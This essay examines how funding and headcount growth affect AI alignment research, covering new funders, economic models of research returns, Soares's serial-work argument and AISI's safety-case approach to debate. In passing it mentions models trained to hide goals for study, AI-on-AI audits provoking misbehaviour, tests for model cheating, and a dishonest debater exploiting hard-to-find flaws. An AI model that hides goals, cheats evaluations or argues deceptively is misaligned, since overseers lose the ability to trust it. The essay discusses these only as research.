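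OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the money. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company says it wants to support independent research and conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading AI companies. For its own fellowship, however, it prefers experimental work. These policies are compatible, because a company can pay outsiders to try what its own staff don't. Together, though, they suggest that conceptual research will depend on outside funding even when a company thinks it is valuable.

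Resolution is a far larger investment in theory. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies pure mathematics to the study of AI models, founded it in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, announced in July, is the funder's largest yet in technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million of this is the basic grant and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. The basic grant alone is larger than everything the dataset lists for evaluations.

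Resolution's founders think research at AI companies leaves a gap. Irving, Alex HT and colleagues argue in *Sequent* that the companies' experiments are unlikely to make anyone confident, before a superintelligent system is trained, that it will be safe. Experiments can show how existing models behave, but superintelligence may behave differently. A good theory might apply to systems that don't exist yet. The founders plan several lines of theoretical and experimental work, and accept that all of them could fail.

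They also have a reason to start now, because AI systems have become good enough to make real progress on theory. Theoretical results are often easier to check than experimental ones. A proof is either valid or not, whereas a rising score on a safety test may only mean that researchers have got better at the test. This argument is strongest for mathematics, where the steps are precise, and weaker for whether the mathematics describes a real AI system, which a proof checker cannot determine.

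Some of this money is reviving the direction that the dataset shows fading. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced a team of five, including Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, to continue research in the spirit of MIRI's old group. They were already working on these problems, so the grant has so far mainly given them a new employer and more resources. Gillen's plan to recruit more experienced researchers, and later interns and junior staff, would do more to increase the number of people working on theory.

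Jacob Tsimerman founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September 2026 with Andrew Critch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that it aims to develop precise methods for measuring the risks of AI and will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who build advanced models. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that the first semester begins in January and that the institute was still looking for more funders in November.

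If a semester is four months, 30 visiting professors will do ten years of work between them, which is less than 2% of what McAleese's 604 researchers do in a year. The effect on theory would be proportionally larger because few people work on it. The effect depends mostly on whether the professors keep working on alignment after they go home.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) created a £59 million programme to develop mathematical guarantees of AI safety, but in May 2026 it narrowed the programme to building better tools and using them on important cybersecurity problems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to rapid advances in AI. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, also from ARIA, lists 15 smaller projects that the agency still funds with up to £500,000 each, including one on how to elicit a model's knowledge.

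### Attention, models or employers

Attention to AI risk best explains the growth of government evaluations. After public concern rose sharply in 2023, the British and American governments set up institutes to test advanced models, and Canada and Australia later did the same. Without that concern, so many governments probably would not have done this around the same time.

But governments later used the money differently from how worried members of the public might have wished. In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and began to focus more on cyberattacks. American concern about AI was as high that year as in 2023. It seems that governments created the institutes because of growing attention to AI risk, but that governments' own priorities had more influence over what the institutes did next.

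A few worried donors were funding AI governance well before most of the public cared about it, so public attention explains less of the growth in governance grants than the dates suggest. In the dataset, these grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023. ChatGPT came out in the last five weeks of 2022, so it can explain little of the rise up to that year. The figures quoted for the series also omit 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found CSET.

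The arrival of capable models best explains the move from theory to experiments, because the timing fits. A series of papers on the internal circuits of neural networks began in March 2020, and OpenAI released GPT-3 that summer. Redwood Research opened in 2021 and received $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy the same year. Agent foundations almost disappears from the dataset after 2021. All this happened before ChatGPT brought AI wide public attention. Later directions depended on capable models even more directly. For example, researchers couldn't train a language model to hide a goal and study how it did so until language models were capable of hiding one.

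Employers and mentors better explain the smaller choices, such as which experiments people run and which teams survive. Their influence is hard to separate from that of the models, since companies prefer experiments partly because they have models to experiment on. The clearest evidence that employers matter independently is the Superalignment team and Google DeepMind's change of approach. Other organisations had similar models and faced the same public concern but did not make the same choices.

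Tsimerman's move shows how the causes can combine. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* notes that Tsimerman co-wrote a paper in 2025 about ways AI could kill most or all of humanity, so the worry came before the public surge of September 2026. AI had also entered Tsimerman's field. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous geometry problem that had once been attempted by Tsimerman, who called the result really impressive.

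AI's success in mathematics may now be drawing mathematicians towards alignment, much as language models drew in machine-learning researchers after 2022. Astral Codex Ten advertised Tsimerman's institute to mathematicians depressed about AI's progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, saying that this work could not be automated. Resolution, however, received $160 million partly by arguing that much of this work can be automated.

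## How much progress each added researcher buys

Nobody has measured how much an added alignment researcher contributes, because alignment has no agreed unit of progress. Evidence from other fields suggests that doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the rate of discovery. Whether the problem also gets easier as the field grows depends on how much each discovery helps people make the next one.

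### Problems of unknown difficulty

Some problems are so poorly understood that nobody can say whether they will take a thousand years of work or a million. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt gives four examples: an economical fusion reactor, the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics, a machine superintelligence and a concrete description of human values. The essay models each problem as having a fixed difficulty, D. People have no solution until they have spent D resources, and then they have a complete one. Let x be the lowest plausible value of D and y the highest, and suppose that D is equally likely to fall within any doubling between them. Once people have spent z, their chance of having succeeded is

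chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose alignment could take anything from 1,000 to 1,000,000 years of researchers' work, and each doubling of work within that range is equally likely to reach the solution. That chance is ln 2 / ln 1,000, or about 10%. In a decade, a field of 300 people does 3,000 years of work, a field of 600 does 6,000 and a field of 1,200 does 12,000. Going from 300 to 600 researchers adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success within the decade, and so does going from 600 to 1,200. But the second step takes 600 new people instead of 300, so each of them contributes half as much. These are logarithmic returns, the case in which tractability, as 80,000 Hours defines it, stays constant, because every doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success.

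If researchers put in 10,000 years of work without success, they have ruled out the easier possibilities, and the next doubling has a 15% chance of working instead of 10%. The chance rises only because the model assumes an upper limit on how much work the problem could need, so each failure leaves fewer possibilities below that limit. Cotton-Barratt also considers a version with no upper limit, in which each doubling has the same chance of working however many have failed. Both versions assume that the problem has a solution.

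The argument assumes we know nothing about the problem, so anyone who does know something about it should adjust the conclusion. For example, nobody could have delivered a Covid vaccine to billions of people for $2 million, so doubling the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved nothing directly. Alignment might be similar if any solution needs years of routine testing. Cotton-Barratt also warns that nearly all the difficulty may lie in a single sub-question, in which case answering the others helps very little. This gives researchers a reason not to be reassured by rapid progress on today's models if they think the hard part is aligning systems far more capable than people.

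A research field usually has many problems rather than one. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that returns should still be roughly logarithmic, because people tend to solve the easy and valuable problems first. If so, a field whose resources grow exponentially should make about the same amount of progress each year. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has followed this pattern, rising roughly linearly while spending grew exponentially. By the same reasoning, if alignment staff kept growing at McAleese's estimated rate of 21% a year, each year would bring as much progress as the last but need 21% more people.

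Added researchers may help more in new fields. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the number of all contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. Under the square-root relationship, a field of 300 people would have about 17 first-rate contributors, a field of 600 would have 24 and a field of 1,200 would have 35. The second doubling adds more first-rate contributors than the first, but fewer per added researcher. Cotton-Barratt doubts that counting such people is a good measure of progress, and the same doubt would apply to counting alignment researchers.

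### Duplicated effort and accumulated knowledge

Economists have a more detailed model, which they developed to explain how research produces economic growth:

rate of progress = δL^λA^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing knowledge, and δ (delta) covers everything else that affects research productivity. The exponents λ (lambda) and φ (phi) determine how much L and A matter, respectively. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) explains a simpler version without λ, and *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reviews ways of estimating a version with both exponents.

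If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling it makes progress only about 41% faster, since 2^0.5 is about 1.41. The usual explanation for a λ below 1 is that people duplicate each other's work, although having to do some steps in order would have a similar effect. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns from adding researchers.

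Jones writes that past discoveries could make later ones easier, in which case φ is positive, or harder, in which case φ is negative. The negative case is like fishing in a pond with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. If the stock of knowledge doubles, each researcher becomes 41% more productive when φ is 0.5 and 29% less productive when φ is −0.5. When φ is zero, productivity doesn't change.

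The two parameters separate the effect of more work from the effect of an easier problem. λ determines how much faster the field moves when more people work with the knowledge it already has, and φ determines whether past work makes the problem easier. Suppose 600 people join a field of 600, stay for ten years and then leave. With λ at 0.5, the field makes progress 41% faster from the day they arrive. If φ is zero, the field returns to exactly its old pace when they leave. If φ is positive, it then moves faster than it would have without them, because it has their tools and results. If φ is negative, it moves slower, because they took the easy discoveries.

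Changes in δ are easy to mistake for a positive φ, since both make researchers more productive over time. Amodei's argument that researchers can learn much more from current models than from those of 2023 is mostly about δ. Capabilities researchers built those models, and alignment researchers could have studied them even if their own field had not grown. If Amodei is right, alignment has become more tractable, but that isn't evidence that hiring more alignment researchers made it more tractable.

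Equipment can matter more to research than people. *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* (2024) attributes at least 77% of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to inputs other than researchers' labour. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) find that researchers and their equipment complement each other, so adding people helps less when equipment is scarce. For alignment, the most important equipment is computing power. A new hire at a company with plenty of it may contribute far more than the same person would on a team that has to wait for it. Head counts such as McAleese's would not show this difference.

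### Fields that are too small

λ could also be above 1, so that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, mention this possibility, which the economist Michael Kremer raised because of network effects. A field may need a certain size before it can support specialists, independent reviewers or people who build tools for everyone else.

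Suppose a shared set of tools takes five people to build and maintain, and makes every other researcher 25% more productive. A field of 20 is better off without the tools, because the remaining 15 would do the work of only about 19. In a field of 40, the remaining 35 would do the work of about 44. Growing from 20 people to 40 therefore raises the field's output by about 119%. Growing from 400 to 800 raises it by only about 101%, because the toolmakers are already a tiny share of the staff. The gain beyond doubling comes mostly around the size at which the tools begin to increase total output, which is 25 people in this example.

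Alignment as a whole has probably passed that stage. 80,000 Hours allows for exceptions to diminishing returns in fields with fewer than about 100 people, and alignment has several hundred researchers. Some research directions are still much smaller. Resolution's agent foundations team has five people. They can hardly spare one to write software for the rest, and they may struggle to find a qualified reviewer they don't already work with. Ten more researchers could make a bigger difference in agent foundations than in interpretability, if agent foundations is worth pursuing at all.

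### Measurements of falling productivity

Bloom and colleagues measured how research productivity, defined as the output of ideas divided by the number of researchers, changed as several fields grew. For most fields, they measured output as a percentage growth rate, such as the growth in the number of transistors on a chip. For medicine, they used new drugs or years of life saved. They usually estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. For individual diseases, they counted scientific publications instead.

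| Field and period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | Rose 23-fold | Fell 41-fold |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Rose 18-fold | Fell 18-fold |
| Corn seed, 1969–2009 | Rose 23-fold | Fell 52-fold |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | Rose 9-fold | Fell 5-fold |
| Breast cancer (clinical trials), 1975–2006 | Rose 16-fold | Fell 23-fold |
| Cotton (including crop protection), 1969–2009 | Rose 1.7-fold | Rose 1.7-fold |

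Chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 that took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. For the whole US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years. Among the crops Bloom and colleagues studied, cotton was the only one for which research productivity didn't fall, and only when they included research on pests and weeds. Research productivity also fell at more than 85% of the publicly listed companies in their sample.

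"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that no research effort is lost to duplication (λ = 1), so any duplication shows up in its figures as falling productivity. The paper argues that a lower λ would change only the size of the decline, and that productivity would still fall even if the growth in research effort were halved.

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues raise the more serious objection, showing that the result for chips depends on measuring progress in percentages. The industry was adding transistors to each chip more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. On the same data, each researcher had become about 64,000 times more productive if an idea is defined as adding a fixed number of transistors, but 18 times less productive if it is defined as adding a fixed percentage. Guzey and colleagues also object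 that Bloom and colleagues switched to counting years of life for medicine, where progress looked linear, but kept percentages for crops, whose yields had also risen linearly.

The formula shows what the two sides are measuring. Bloom and colleagues estimate an exponent, β (beta), which equals 1 − φ. For chips, β is 0.2, so φ is 0.8. Past discoveries helped researchers a great deal, but not enough to keep up the same percentage growth without more people. "Ideas are getting harder to find" can therefore describe a field in which earlier work is very useful. For the whole economy, β is 3.4 and φ is −2.4, so past discoveries made later ones harder by either measure.

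The right measure for alignment depends on what the field has to achieve. If it has to solve a fixed list of problems, a φ of 0.8 would be excellent news, because each solution would speed up the next. But if it has to keep pace with systems whose abilities grow by a constant percentage, it would be like the chip industry, which needed about 7% more researchers every year to maintain its growth of 35%. The field could then get steadily better at its work and still fall behind if it stopped adding researchers.

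Other critics accept more of the data but dispute the explanation. According to the blog Nintil, Intel's enormous spending accounted for much of the fall in research productivity for chips. Nintil's calculation without Intel, which counted only the manufacturer TSMC and the makers of chip equipment, still showed a roughly eightfold fall between 1995 and 2015. The decline seems to hold for any reasonable choice of companies.

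In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separated two steps that Bloom and colleagues had combined, from research to ideas and from ideas to economic growth. They measured ideas by patents, using data on all US firms, including unlisted ones. Patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. Within a firm, doubling research spending was associated with about 20% more patents at the start of the period and 39% more at the end. These are correlations, and many important ideas are never patented. But if Fort and colleagues are right, research kept producing ideas at a good rate, and economic growth slowed for other reasons. Similarly, alignment researchers could produce useful methods and still look unproductive if developers did not adopt them.

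Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, attribute part of the decline in research productivity to a fall in researchers' average ability. The share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s, and they estimate that average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017 as the profession expanded. That part of the decline should end once the share stops rising. Alignment is less likely to run short of able researchers, because even a field of several thousand would be tiny next to the hundreds of thousands of people who build AI systems. Its shortage of experienced supervisors is more likely to slow it down.

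This evidence may have little bearing on a young field. The productivity of cancer research rose considerably between 1975 and the mid-1980s before declining, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas may get easier to find at first in some areas. Their data on chips begin when dozens of companies already made semiconductors, so they would not show an early rise in productivity.

Estimates for new fields also depend heavily on who counts as a researcher. When Bloom and colleagues counted only Intel, which was a tiny company in 1971, the fall in research productivity was 347-fold instead of 18-fold. Erdil and colleagues explain that a narrow measure of a new field starts from almost nothing and so grows much faster than a broad one. The simplest estimate of the returns to research divides the growth rate of progress by the growth rate of effort. Nobody has a data series for progress in alignment,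 but if it grew by a hypothetical 10% a year, the estimate would be 0.48 using McAleese's count of staff, which grows at 21%, and 0.12 using the number of safety papers, which grows at 81%.

Erdil and colleagues write that even where good data exist, researchers often cannot rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of people made no difference. A λ of zero seems implausible, since it would imply that Intel could have dismissed its engineers without slowing its progress, but the data are often too noisy to exclude it. A precise estimate of λ for alignment therefore deserves little trust.

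### Whether AI safety is still neglected

Logarithmic returns give a simple way to compare AI safety with other causes. If every doubling of spending is worth the same, an extra dollar does half as much good when a field already has twice the money. The value of a dollar for AI safety, relative to a dollar for preventing biological catastrophes, is then

relative value = k × B / S

where S is annual spending on AI safety, B is annual spending on biological catastrophes, and k is how many times more important and tractable AI safety is, with both factors combined. Linch's 2023 comparison in Rockwell's thread follows this logic. It takes B as $1 billion and S as about $300 million, the rough total for 2022 that commenters in the thread arrived at. If k is 10, a dollar for AI safety did 33 times as much good as a dollar for biological risk.

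The $300 million figure was already uncertain. One commenter, Thomas Larsen, attributed about $100 million of it to FTX, whose collapse that year left some grants unpaid. Larsen also guessed that AI companies spent about $50 million on their own safety teams.

Spending has since grown much larger, with the main philanthropic funders expected to spend roughly $1.8 billion in 2026. The table repeats Linch's calculation with this figure. It includes two possible spending levels for biological risk, because funders have been expanding that work too and the $1 billion figure may be out of date.

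| Annual spending: AI safety / biological risk | Relative value if k = 10 | Relative value if k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: $0.3bn / $1bn | 33 | 333 |
| 2026, biological spending unchanged: $1.8bn / $1bn | 6 | 56 |
| 2026, biological spending doubled: $1.8bn / $2bn | 11 | 111 |
| Equal value if k = 10: $10bn / $1bn | 1 | 10 |

On these assumptions, AI safety remains the better use of an extra dollar, but its advantage has shrunk by a factor of three to six. Company spending would shrink it further. If each of the 373 safety staff in Olson's count costs $1 million a year in pay and computing power, AI safety receives nearly $2.2 billion, and the 6 in the table becomes 4.6.

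McAleese's estimates imply that the number of technical researchers grew about 2.6-fold between 2022 and 2026, while spending grew sixfold. If the field mainly lacks researchers, the advantage has fallen only from 33 to about 13, assuming the number of people working on biological risk stayed the same. This fits the evidence that money has become easier to find than experienced staff. It also means the new funding is a weaker reason to avoid working in the field than to avoid donating to it.

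The result depends heavily on k, which is a matter of judgment. Linch looked into claims that AI safety was far more than 100 times as important and tractable, and found them unconvincing. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability alone rarely differs by a factor of 100. A gap that large arises only if one problem is unusually easy, returns are far from logarithmic, or nobody has a feasible plan for the harder problem. Some alignment researchers would say that nobody has a feasible plan for alignment. If they are right, k could be much smaller than 10, and biological risk might already be the better choice.

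Linch also suggested a lower threshold for individuals. With k at 10, a generally talented person with a moderate advantage in biology should choose biological risk once AI safety receives about $1 billion a year. AI safety now receives more than that. But at the threshold, the formula still makes AI safety ten times as valuable, so the person would have to be about ten times as productive in biology to do more good there. A trained virologist might well be that much more productive, but the threshold is far too low for a programmer with a mild preference for biology.

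Jackson Wagner, another commenter, proposed a different standard. AI safety would stop being neglected when it resembled the campaign against climate change or the American defence industry. Governments would spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it. Tens of thousands of people might work on strategy and law alone, and many more on particular technologies, often just because it was their job. The world would have backup plans, like geoengineering for the climate, and would be at least plausibly on track to deal with the problem.

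By that standard, AI safety is still extremely neglected, since even $1.8 billion is less than 1% of $200 billion. Linch put the world's spending on climate risk lower, at tens of billions of dollars a year, but spending on AI safety falls well short of that too.

The two standards can both be right because they apply to different decisions. Linch's helps a person or donor choose between causes, and a cause can lose that comparison even if society spends far too little on it. Wagner's is about whether society is making a serious attempt to solve the problem. Meeting it wouldn't guarantee that the money was well spent, and an industry of that size could waste a lot. But logarithmic returns give some support to Wagner's ambition. Spending has doubled about two and a half times since 2022. Reaching $200 billion would take almost seven more doublings, and if returns stayed logarithmic up to that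 level, each would add as much to the chance of success as each earlier one did.

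## Work that cannot be divided among more people

If returns are logarithmic, every doubling of the field still adds some progress. Nate Soares argues that some alignment research doesn't work like this because its steps must be done in order. Adding people produces more work of other kinds but does not finish this research any sooner.

In 2022 Soares illustrated the argument with a toy model in which aligning a very capable AI system takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 come in four pieces of 25 consecutive years each. Different people can also work on these four at the same time, but nobody can finish any of them in less than 25 years.

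Forty people can finish all the work in 25 years if four of them do one long piece each and the other 36 do five of the 180 short pieces each. Twenty people would need 50 years, so doubling the team halves the time until it reaches 40 people. A larger team, even one of 10,000, would still need 25 years, because each long piece takes one person that long. With 184 people, for example, 180 would finish the short pieces in five years and then wait 20 years for the other four.

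As long as the pieces fit together neatly, the rule is

time to finish = the larger of W/N and L

where W is the total work in person-years, N is the number of people and L is the length of the longest chain of steps. The table keeps W at 1,000 and changes the serial part.

| Serial work | Shortest possible time | People needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Four pieces of 25 years (Soares's example) | 25 years | 40 |
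| Twenty pieces of 25 years | 25 years | 40 |
| Ten pieces of 10 years | 10 years | 100 |
| Twenty pieces of 5 years | 5 years | 200 |
| Four pieces of 25 years, each needing the one before | 100 years | 10 |

In the second row, half the work is serial instead of a tenth, yet the shortest time is the same because it depends on the length of the longest chain of serial work. Nobody has measured that length. Soares chose 25 years as an illustration and thinks even that is fast for the kind of progress alignment needs.

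Soares also thought it more realistic that only a tenth of researchers would do the right work, and only half the time, so 5% of the field's effort would count. Finishing the short pieces in 25 years would then take about 720 people. At McAleese's growth rate, the field would have about 770 technical researchers in December 2026. So even if Soares's invented numbers were right, the field's growth up to now would have been useful, though further growth would not finish the work any sooner.

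### The same limit in computing

Computer designers face a similar limit when they add processors to a machine. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions a computer carried out were housekeeping, such as managing data, and seemed to be sequential. Better design might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Extra processors could therefore make the computer only five to seven times faster, however many there were. The general rule became known as Amdahl's law:

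speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here s is the share of the work that is serial and N is the number of processors. As N grows, the speedup approaches 1/s, so a program that is 10% serial can never run more than ten times faster.

Soares's model differs slightly from Amdahl's formula, in which the parallel work and the serial work cannot overlap. Suppose that a single 25-year piece has to be finished before the other 975 person-years of work can start. Forty people would then take about 49 years and 400 people about 27. Amdahl's formula might describe alignment better if researchers can't tell which experiments are worth doing until somebody has found the right concepts. A large field would still be useful in that case, but only after those concepts had been found.

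In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) objected that people usually use a bigger computer to solve a bigger problem in the same time, rather than the same problem faster, and that most of the added work can be done in parallel. On three scientific programs with a serial share of 0.4% to 0.8%, a machine with 1,024 processors achieved speedups of more than 1,000. Amdahl's formula would have allowed at most about 200.

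The objection applies to some alignment research. Ten times as many people can test ten times as many models for cheating in the same month, and the extra coverage is useful. But if the field needs one particular answer before a deadline, the size of the problem is fixed and Amdahl's version applies.

### Observing models and finding concepts

According to Soares, research is easier to divide the closer it stays to the behaviour of existing systems. A thousand people can read the records of a thousand AI agents without waiting for one another. With good enough interpretability tools, many researchers could also work out how one particular model thinks, although Soares doubts that the tools will get that far. Research is harder to divide when it needs a theory of minds or of optimisation, or concepts that nobody has yet. Much current alignment work falls between these two kinds.

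Soares's examples of serial work are Einstein's theory of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, each of which seems to have needed someone to spend years rethinking the basic ideas. Soares thinks progress in mathematical analysis and quantum physics took more than one generation. The first built each field around slightly wrong concepts, and their students learned enough from this work to understand the problem while being young enough to look at it differently. If alignment needs three such rounds, hiring more researchers will not make it possible to finish them in five years.

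These are famous cases of individual genius, so they are weak evidence about how most discoveries happen. Even Einstein had help with the geometry from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, and Grothendieck wrote with Jean Dieudonné. One reader suggested listing important discoveries and checking how much of each had to happen in sequence. That would be much better evidence than a few examples chosen to support the claim.

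Other critics doubt that alignment resembles mathematics or physics. They argue that machine learning has advanced quickly without decades of conceptual work, and that many people can do engineering at once, as countries have shown in wartime. Defenders of Soares's view reply that engineers can divide the work only once someone has worked out what to build, and that alignment hasn't reached this stage. The two sides disagree largely about whether today's methods are a rough version of the solution or the wrong approach.

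Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier argued that making AI safe depends on insights that build on one another, whereas people can assemble a powerful but unsafe system from many separate pieces. If so, doubling the size of both fields would help capabilities research more than safety research. A contributor to the discussion *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* points to an interview in which Paul Christiano appears to reject this argument. Capabilities research may also have long serial steps, in which case adding people to it would not bring dangerous systems much closer either.

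### Researchers who arrive near the deadline

Soares developed the model to answer people who advance capabilities and alignment together and think the trade is worthwhile. If dangerous AI is 26 years away and the longest piece of alignment research takes 25 years, there is time to finish that piece. A project that completes all 900 years of parallel work but brings dangerous AI two years closer makes success impossible, because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year piece.

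The same reasoning applies if many talented researchers join late. Soares imagines a conscientious capabilities researcher who expects alignment to become much easier once very capable systems exist, because the best scientists will take the problem seriously, there will be plenty of money, and they will have a real misaligned system to study. Soares doubts that people will behave so sensibly, but argues that relying on this would fail even if they did. Thousands of new researchers could do thousands of person-years of work in a year, but only one year of any task that has to be done in sequence.

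On this view, slowing down AI development could help in a way that recruitment cannot, by allowing more time for work that can't be divided. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which would help if the longest piece of that work took three years but would make little difference if it took 25. The time remaining also depends on when the work started. Resolution's agent foundations team is continuing research that began years ago, so paying the same few people for another decade may be more valuable than a larger programme that lasts three years.

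The calendar time that serial work takes depends on how productive the researcher is. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, points out that making researchers more productive lets one person do in sequence what would otherwise have needed several people. Someone who works twice as fast can finish a 25-year piece of work in twelve and a half years. Soares thinks that good operations staff and other help can roughly double a leading researcher's speed. People who discussed the problem also suggested keeping experts on call to explain unfamiliar mathematics and taking over researchers' household chores. Newcomers can therefore shorten serial work without doing any of it themselves, and AI assistants might shorten it much further.

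### Dividing theoretical work

The alignment team at UK AISI thinks people can divide much more of the theory than Soares's examples suggest. In May 2025 it proposed writing a rough safety case, an argument that an AI system is safe, before anyone can prove all of it. The gaps then become separate problems, which the team can hand to specialists who have never worked on alignment.

The team's first example is debate, a training method meant to make honest, accurate answers the winning strategy in an argument between AI systems. Its safety case needs four claims to be true:

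- Training has taught the systems to play the game well.
- The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
- The systems will behave in much the same way after release.
- Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

A game theorist can work on the second claim while machine-learning researchers study whether the first is true of real models. The team wrote that most of its open problems did not depend on progress on the others, and that there were already enough problems for ten times as many alignment theorists. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) adds that the team can check the answers with proofs and experiments. That makes it easier to use work by outsiders who don't share the team's intuitions.

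But if any of the four claims fails, good work on the other three won't make debate safe. Theory predicts that a dishonest system could quickly construct an argument whose flaw an honest one would take far too long to find. The second claim fails unless someone can fix this, and the team was developing a new form of debate to do so. A reader who expected debate to fail acknowledged that some of the results would probably be useful elsewhere. Still, somebody has to find the right argument before others can divide it up, and finding it may be the sort of conceptual work that Soares considers serial.

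Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, gave reasons to hope that finding the right argument might not take decades. *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, a write-up of his October 2025 talk mainly by Edmund Lau, estimates that people have put only a few thousand person-years into alignment, mostly on a handful of approaches. In theoretical computer science, one new idea has sometimes made easy a problem that had seemed hopeless. Public-key cryptography, for example, grew out of the realisation that some calculations are easy to do but very hard to reverse. An expert from another field may already have the concept that alignment lacks, which would make the serial part short, though nobody can know that in advance.

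### Making several attempts at once

Theorists have found it hard to speed up each other's work by collaborating. In 2023 Soares wrote that leading alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many would not finish in a quarter of the time. Yudkowsky's work does not speed up Christiano's, for example, and each talented newcomer tends to start in another direction. Soares had tried several ways to get people who could lead research to pursue the same direction, but none worked. If every direction took 30 years, starting more of them would not produce an answer earlier.

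Critics answered that research directions vary in how long they take, so starting more of them makes an early success more likely. If each attempt has the same chance of succeeding every year and takes 30 years on average, the first success among ten independent attempts would come after an average of three years. Ten people would finish a single 30-year project in the same time if they could divide it perfectly.

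It is very generous to assume that success is as likely in a researcher's first year as in the twentieth. If every attempt needs 15 years of groundwork and then another 15 on average, ten parallel attempts produce a first success after about 16 and a half years, and a thousand still need about 15. Parallel attempts protect the field against choosing a bad direction, but they can't shorten the groundwork that every direction needs.

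### Teaching and coordinating newcomers

Extra people can even slow a project down. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", a claim now called Brooks's law. Brooks called this an outrageous oversimplification, according to *Adding manpower*, but experienced staff do have to stop and teach the newcomers, and the team has to divide up the work again. In a passage about a three-person team, quoted in Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law*, he concluded that keeping the original three and moving the deadline would give a better product sooner than adding people.

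The word "late" matters because new hires slow a team down before they speed it up. Suppose two people join a team of three, and one of the three spends a month teaching them full time. The team does two person-months of work that month instead of three, then five a month afterwards. It catches up with the original team after six weeks, so the new hires help if the deadline is a year away but do harm if it is a month away.

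Learning to do original alignment research can take much longer than a month. If it took two years and the teacher kept half of each week for research, the team would catch up after two and a half years. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano argued in the 2026 Hinton Lectures that AI will probably improve much faster in 2027 and 2028. If those years matter most, some people who start training now will take up more of the field's time than they give back. This is less of a worry for experienced engineers who can work on tests or monitoring after a few weeks.

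Adding people also makes coordination harder. According to the programmers' dictionary entry *Brooks's Law*, the gain from splitting up work grows in proportion to the number of people, but the effort of coordinating and merging their work grows with the square of that number. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who may need to talk, and a team of 50 has 1,225. If those 50 people work in ten independent teams of five, there are only 100 such pairs within the teams. The entry also notes that the law is incomplete.

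Brooks's law therefore applies quite well to a single alignment team but much less to the field as a whole. A new group in Oxford doesn't delay a group in Berkeley unless it hires away the senior staff or takes up their time. But independent groups avoid coordination work partly by not combining their results. If alignment needs many results to fit together in one safety case, somebody will eventually have to do that work. Choosing problems that people can solve separately, as AISI proposes, reduces the amount of coordination needed.

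### Improving alignment one model at a time

Jan Leike's account of alignment does not obviously include a 25-year step. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that researchers can improve their safeguards a little with each new model. His evidence includes audits in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models from September and November 2025 did much better on these audits than those from May. In one case, adding a modest amount of targeted training almost eliminated one type of misbehaviour. Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

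This work is partly serial too, because nobody can study the next model before it exists. But the steps take months instead of decades, and many people can work on each one. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso similarly argues in Transformer that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn from it. Garriga-Alonso thinks no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because models improve fairly smoothly and cost so much to build. Yudkowsky doubts there is enough time for this approach before AI becomes too capable.

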